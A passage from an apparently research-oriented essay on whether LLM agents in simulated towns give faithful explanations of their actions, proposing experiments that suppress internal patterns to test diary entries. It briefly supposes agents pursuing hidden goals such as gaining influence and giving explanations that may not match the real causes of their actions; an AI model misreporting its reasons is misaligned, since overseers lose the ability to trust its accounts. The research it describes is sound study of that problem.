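The argument about descriptions is stronger, and it applies directly to simulated towns. When Flora proposed a tax on inaction, it may have been trying to make idleness expensive, to follow its role or to gain influence. If all three describe the same activity, no probe will identify which is the real goal. But experimenters don't need to settle this to test whether a statement affects what an agent does. They can find out whether the diary entry about the footbridge causes Ilse to go to the bridge without deciding whether Ilse really wants to repair it or to be a good carpenter.

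Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals may be useful in suitable settings. They propose watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, and looking for features such as persistence without assuming that the agents have internal goals. This would help to predict what agents do, but it would not show a reader of Flora's diary whether the reasons in it made any difference.

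### Why nobody has done this in a simulated town

No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to agents in a long social simulation. Mehta and Datta came fairly close by comparing an agent's internal states with and without a plan, but their agent did short household tasks alone. One obstacle is that the agents in Emergence World and MicroVerse run on commercial models, whose activations outside researchers can't record. For the same reason, Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original Claude models.

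Another obstacle is that the model's internal activity during a decision soon disappears. Emergence World's program assembles a new prompt at every turn, so an agent explaining why it set a fire yesterday has only the text in that prompt and can't look back at the state in which it made the decision. Its diary can be right about the cause only if the text contains evidence of the cause, the agent still has the same habits, or it guesses well.

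Researchers could get around both obstacles by running the invented town on an open model and questioning Ilse before its context changes. Suppose Ilse goes to the footbridge and immediately explains that it was worried about children falling in. The researchers would restore the simulation to nine o'clock, suppress the pattern for danger to children, and rerun the morning many times. If Ilse went to the bridge just as often, the worry probably didn't cause the trip. If it went less often, and stopped mentioning the children when it did go, its explanation would have passed the test. Researchers have not yet tested any diary entry from a simulated town this way.
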